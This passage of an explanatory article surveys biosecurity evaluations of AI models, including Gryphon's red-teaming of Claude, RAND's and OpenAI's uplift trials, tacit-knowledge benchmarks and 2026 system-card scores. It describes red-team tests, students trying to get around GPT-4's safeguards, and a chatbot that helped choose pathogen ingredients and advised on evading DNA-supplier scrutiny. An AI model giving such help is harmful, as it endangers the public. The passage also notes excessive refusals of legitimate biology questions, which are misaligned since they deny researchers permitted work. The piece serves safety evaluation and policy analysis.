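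Anthropic then hired Gryphon again to look beyond weapons. The firm held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who discussed which misuses were most dangerous and what gaps in knowledge currently prevent them. Casagrande said the misuses they identified included collapsing an ecosystem, making life worse for an ethnic minority, crippling the industries that depend on biology, breaking into or disrupting laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and reconstructing what officials had removed from sensitive scientific documents. Anthropic could use the list to train its models not to help with them. Esvelt argued for asking experts first, telling The New York Times, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." A longer list also means more refusals for ecologists and vaccine researchers with legitimate questions. By 2026, Anthropic openly acknowledged accepting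 some excessive refusals in biology.

By October 2023, Gryphon was working with three leading developers, the US government and the government of another G7 country. In *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, a presentation to the US intelligence agencies' research arm, Gryphon's chief scientific officer described the firm's "Red Lines", levels of capability at which a model's potential for misuse probably outweighs its benefits to science and society (Rush, 2023). These resemble the benchmark Casagrande wanted for gain-of-function research in 2016, since both require deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable.

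### The box at the White House

In April 2023, Casagrande carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, to brief officials on AI and biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the box as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes containing the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The ingredients had been chosen with a chatbot's help and included synthetic DNA, which companies make to order.

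Accounts differ on which chatbot was involved. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for help assembling a deadly pathogen, put the pieces it suggested into test tubes and packed the box, which a colleague took to the White House. The newspaper did not name the colleague, but the other details match Casagrande's visit. This account is more reliable than two earlier ones that connect the box with Claude, since it apparently comes from Esvelt himself. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024) presented the box as a result of Gryphon's testing for Anthropic, and Hiebert (2025) wrote in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* that Claude had recommended the contents.

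The box, which Casagrande himself called a stunt, is better evidence of a weakness in the sale of synthetic DNA. Some suppliers check their customers less carefully than others, and officials heard that chatbots could advise a buyer on avoiding scrutiny. Hiebert took the briefing as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction, which is far too strong, because an MIT genetic engineer asked the questions and could judge the answers, and nobody assembled anything.

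It still made an impression. Bloomberg reported that the early briefings began a large government effort on biological risk. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the order called for a study of how AI models trained on biological data could raise or reduce biological risk. The box was probably only a small reason for the order, because Anthropic was also briefing officials that year. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a recent series of similar briefings between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies.

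### The objection from tacit knowledge

Some specialists in biological weapons thought the AI companies had misunderstood what makes these weapons hard to produce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the US and Soviet programs, told Semafor that a model can't replace tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people gain by working in a laboratory.

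She explained the idea at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One of her examples comes from laser research. Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists thought were too good to be true. The test involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread, and the Soviets had greased theirs with oil from their own skin. After the Cold War, a Soviet scientist demonstrated the technique at a British laboratory, but the British team still needed about a year to match the results.

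She argued that biology is harder because living material varies with the water, the air and how a person handles it, and because skill with one organism doesn't carry over to another. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new weapons laboratory with accomplished virologists, who took about five years to learn the work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American program, which had no such teachers at the start, told her they had needed about two decades.

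Another problem, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Semafor, is that nobody can predict how a newly released pathogen will behave in a human population. Virologists can't reliably do so even for new strains of the intensely studied virus that causes COVID-19. This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI system could design a new pathogen to order. It is a weaker argument against the risk of someone copying a known pathogen, and an attacker may not care much about precision.

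Casagrande replied in the same article that the models were "developing extremely, extremely fast" and knew much more science than he had expected. His reply addresses doubts about what the models know, but not the argument that written advice can't teach manual skill. The postdoctoral-level troubleshooting in his Senate statement is better evidence, because much of a supervisor's job is helping students work out why an experiment failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered in the interview that the user must first notice that something has gone wrong, and where. She recalled that inspectors found Iraq's and Libya's uranium centrifuges still in their delivery crates because nobody there knew how to use them. She would not rule out AI someday helping to produce a biological weapon, but wanted analysts to ask how much a given tool helps a given user.

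She and Casagrande agree that good civilian biologists don't know how to make weapons. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, told The New York Times that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Casagrande thought the models could help trained scientists with this step. She disagrees with him about how much of that missing knowledge anyone can put into words.

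In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that much tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that safety assessments which rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on a Georgetown University site, defends the older view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. It adds that a weapons program must also fit its separate stages together, a task that Gryphon's question-by-question method could not test.

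The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry, but it involved explosives, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the variability of living things. Brent and McKelvey's other evidence, past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses, is more relevant. But a written procedure can fail in a new place. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Belgian postdoc who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single step of a poliovirus experiment. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different.

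## Experiments with participants and test questions

The red-teaming of Claude lacked a comparison with people who had no model. In the summer of 2023, Gryphon helped RAND make that comparison in a small uplift trial conducted on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the final results.

### RAND's planning exercise

Gryphon helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges. The participants played attackers in teams of three. Most teams were supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Twelve such teams worked on four fictional scenarios, one of which featured a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed models, A or B. RAND assigned the teams at random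 and gave them seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

Four judges scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four others scored it for operational feasibility, meaning the practical side of carrying out an attack. RAND combined the two scores as a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalizes plans with uneven scores. A plan with two scores of 3 gets a 3, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

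| Average score | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4.13 | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.13 (p = 0.22) |
| Operational | 3.06 | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (p = 0.87) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large from the internet-only teams if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.)

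Taken together, the teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on viability than the teams without them (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

A month before RAND published its results, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side significantly better, but that the science showed no significant difference. RAND's figures support his claim about the science but not the one about operations. His claim about operations most likely came from model A's results, since its teams scored 0.88 points higher on operations than teams without a model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, and model B's teams did slightly worse than those without a model. He may also have seen scores from before the judges met to discuss the plans. Their discussion lowered the scores by more than half a point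 on average. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

The exercise had too few teams to detect a difference smaller than about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times larger. The required sample usually grows with the inverse square of the difference, which would make it closer to 20 times larger.

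Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with unusual members, all of which had a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third team, made up of language model specialists, got the highest score, 5.24. However, the judges did not formally discuss its plan, and its members had relied mainly on a careful reading of published gain-of-function research.

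The models' safeguards also affected the result. Model A refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The exercise therefore measured how useful two restricted models were in 2023, and a model without refusals might have helped more.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. A comparison of 12 teams is too small to support that conclusion, because it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thought that RAND might have overstated its results by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the exercise tested only planning. The report itself is more careful, stating that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

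### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI ran a larger trial in which participants worked alone and the experts among them used a model that didn't refuse requests. It published the results on January 31, 2024, as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, with Casagrande as a co-author. Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubrics, trained the participants and supplied the main grader, so the trial was not independent of Gryphon.

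OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions directly, and they worked at a secure site where staff took their phones. The students with GPT-4 used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

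Each person had up to five hours for five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Gryphon based each task on a different organism so nobody could join the answers into a working plan. Its rubrics gave marks out of 10 for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. Someone who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

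A Gryphon virologist graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert and an automated grader then checked the grades. The blinding may have been imperfect because people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, which a grader could have noticed. OpenAI suggested that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how much people wrote down.

Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not make people faster or more inventive, and they found the tasks just as hard. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, and the company concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

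The experts had a more helpful model than the students, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so they were not typical beginners.

### The correction for multiple tests

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by luck. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has no effect and researchers test it on five independent tasks:

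chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With the correction, each task needs a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 or less, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. A task with p = 0.03 would be significant if tested alone, but not as one of five. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 combinations. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value of 0.001 or less.

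OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because no correction would have been necessary. That would be fair if the researchers had named total accuracy as their main measure in advance, but choosing it after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Still, the main finding depends on a statistical choice, and it would be wrong to describe the trial as evidence of no effect.

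The correction also makes it easier to miss a real effect. In another made-up example, a one-sided test that would detect a real benefit 70% of the time at the 0.05 threshold would detect it only about 44% of the time at 0.01. This matters because OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a tripwire, warning when a model needs more caution. A false alarm leads to extra testing or a delayed release, while a missed danger may lead a company to release a model that helps someone make a weapon. OpenAI therefore argued that standard statistical methods, which mainly guard against false alarms, are a poor fit for this kind of testing.

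Even a statistically significant result would not have shown whether a difference of 0.88 points is dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as worrying and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. It also found that detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought that access to laboratories and scientific expertise was probably the bigger obstacle. Specialists who stress tacit knowledge had made a similar argument about the 2023 red-teaming.

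Later in 2024, OpenAI ran another trial that avoided the mismatch between the groups. According to the system card for GPT-4o, the safety report that accompanies the model, the trial randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, ordinary GPT-4o, or a version that didn't refuse. Luca Righetti, an AI governance researcher, read the card's chart as showing that GPT-4o raised novices' pass rates from 20–30% to 50–70%, compared with 30–50% for experts with only the internet. If that reading is right, the benefit was far more than mild.

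### Gryphon's questions about tacit knowledge

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and each one exposes more people to dangerous information, but a company can test every new model on a fixed set of questions at little cost. Gryphon and OpenAI wrote 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about steps where a lack of practical know-how would hold an attacker back. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure. To find others, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. The questions remain unpublished, which should keep them out of models' training data.

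Multiple-choice questions can't test a skill that someone has to learn by hand, and a model that merely guesses will get about 25%.

Righetti examined the scores that OpenAI published with o1-preview, which it released in September 2024. GPT-4o had scored 66.7% on Gryphon's questions, and a nearly finished version of o1-preview had scored 69.1%. The test had 60 questions, so the difference is one or two answers. OpenAI cited this test and two others in arguing that o1-preview could not give a novice much help with laboratory work.

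Righetti argued that a test can support such a conclusion only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Nobody could tell whether 69% was a failure, because OpenAI hadn't said how experts did. Difficult question sets often contain disputed or wrong answers, so experts may score well below 100%. This is a strong objection, since a score of 69% would be reassuring if experts got 95% and alarming if they got 60%.

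Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also lacked expert scores and compared the model only with Google's earlier models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores to the report's six biology and chemistry results. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

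OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since given a "consensus expert baseline" of 80% for Gryphon's questions, based on the most common expert answer to each one. Both of the 2024 models scored below that, but a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. If five experts each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time. A model could therefore score below the consensus and still do better than most of the experts who contributed to it. The baseline provides the comparison that Righetti asked for, but it doesn't prove that o1-preview was worse than an individual expert.

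### Still in use in 2026

OpenAI was still using the questions and crediting Gryphon by name more than two years after Deloitte bought the firm's assets. The questions appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, covers a model for approved life sciences organizations and includes the questions under the heading "Biorisk knowledge".

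By September, refusals had made the results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% (38 of 60 questions), lower than GPT-4o's score two years earlier. If every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer counts as correct, the score rises to 90% (54 of 60). Astra's true level of knowledge is probably between the two scores. To match the expert consensus, it would have needed to get ten of the 16 questions that make up the difference right. If it got none of those 16 right and fully answered the other 44, it was correct on 86% of the 44.

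OpenAI is considering retiring the set because models may have reached the point where it no longer tells them apart. The card also reports three other tests of laboratory troubleshooting:

| Test | Questions | Expert comparison score | GPT-6 Astra | Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
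| Gryphon's tacit-knowledge questions | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

(The comparison score is the consensus for Gryphon's questions and roughly the 80th percentile of experts for the other tests.)

Astra beat strong experts at finding errors in procedures that aren't online, but did worse than experts on well-known published ones, where a model should have the advantage. Different experts took each test, so differences between them may explain part of the contrast. Either way, a single question set is a weak basis for a decision about safeguards. OpenAI kept Astra at its "High" level for biology, which covers helping a novice produce a known pathogen. It decided that the model had not reached "Critical", which covers helping an expert create a new one.

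The format of a test can also hide progress. Reed and colleagues give an example from the virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when they had to identify every correct answer. Gryphon's questions use the easier, single-answer format, which may be one reason scores on them have changed so little.

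### Deloitte's questions for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, released with new security measures in May 2025, includes results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues attribute the questions to Deloitte. Former Gryphon staff probably wrote them, since Deloitte had bought Gryphon's business a year earlier.

Reed and colleagues found the results difficult to interpret because Anthropic described the questions only in general terms. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or how detailed its answers had to be. The reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't include sample questions either. Reed and colleagues suggested publishing one example from each set, with the dangerous parts blacked out. OpenAI had disclosed more about its 2024 trial, publishing one of Gryphon's five tasks and some of the marking criteria.

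### Tests at the laboratory bench

Written plans and test questions don't show whether a person can do the work. In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began to study how GPT-4o helps people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and growing them. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes participants asking the model questions as they try to complete an experiment. This comes closer to testing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, because participants have to notice for themselves when something has gone wrong. The tasks are single, harmless steps, so success at them would not show that a novice could make a weapon. GPT-4o is also far less capable than the models of late 2026, so a finding that it gave little help would be weak evidence about them.
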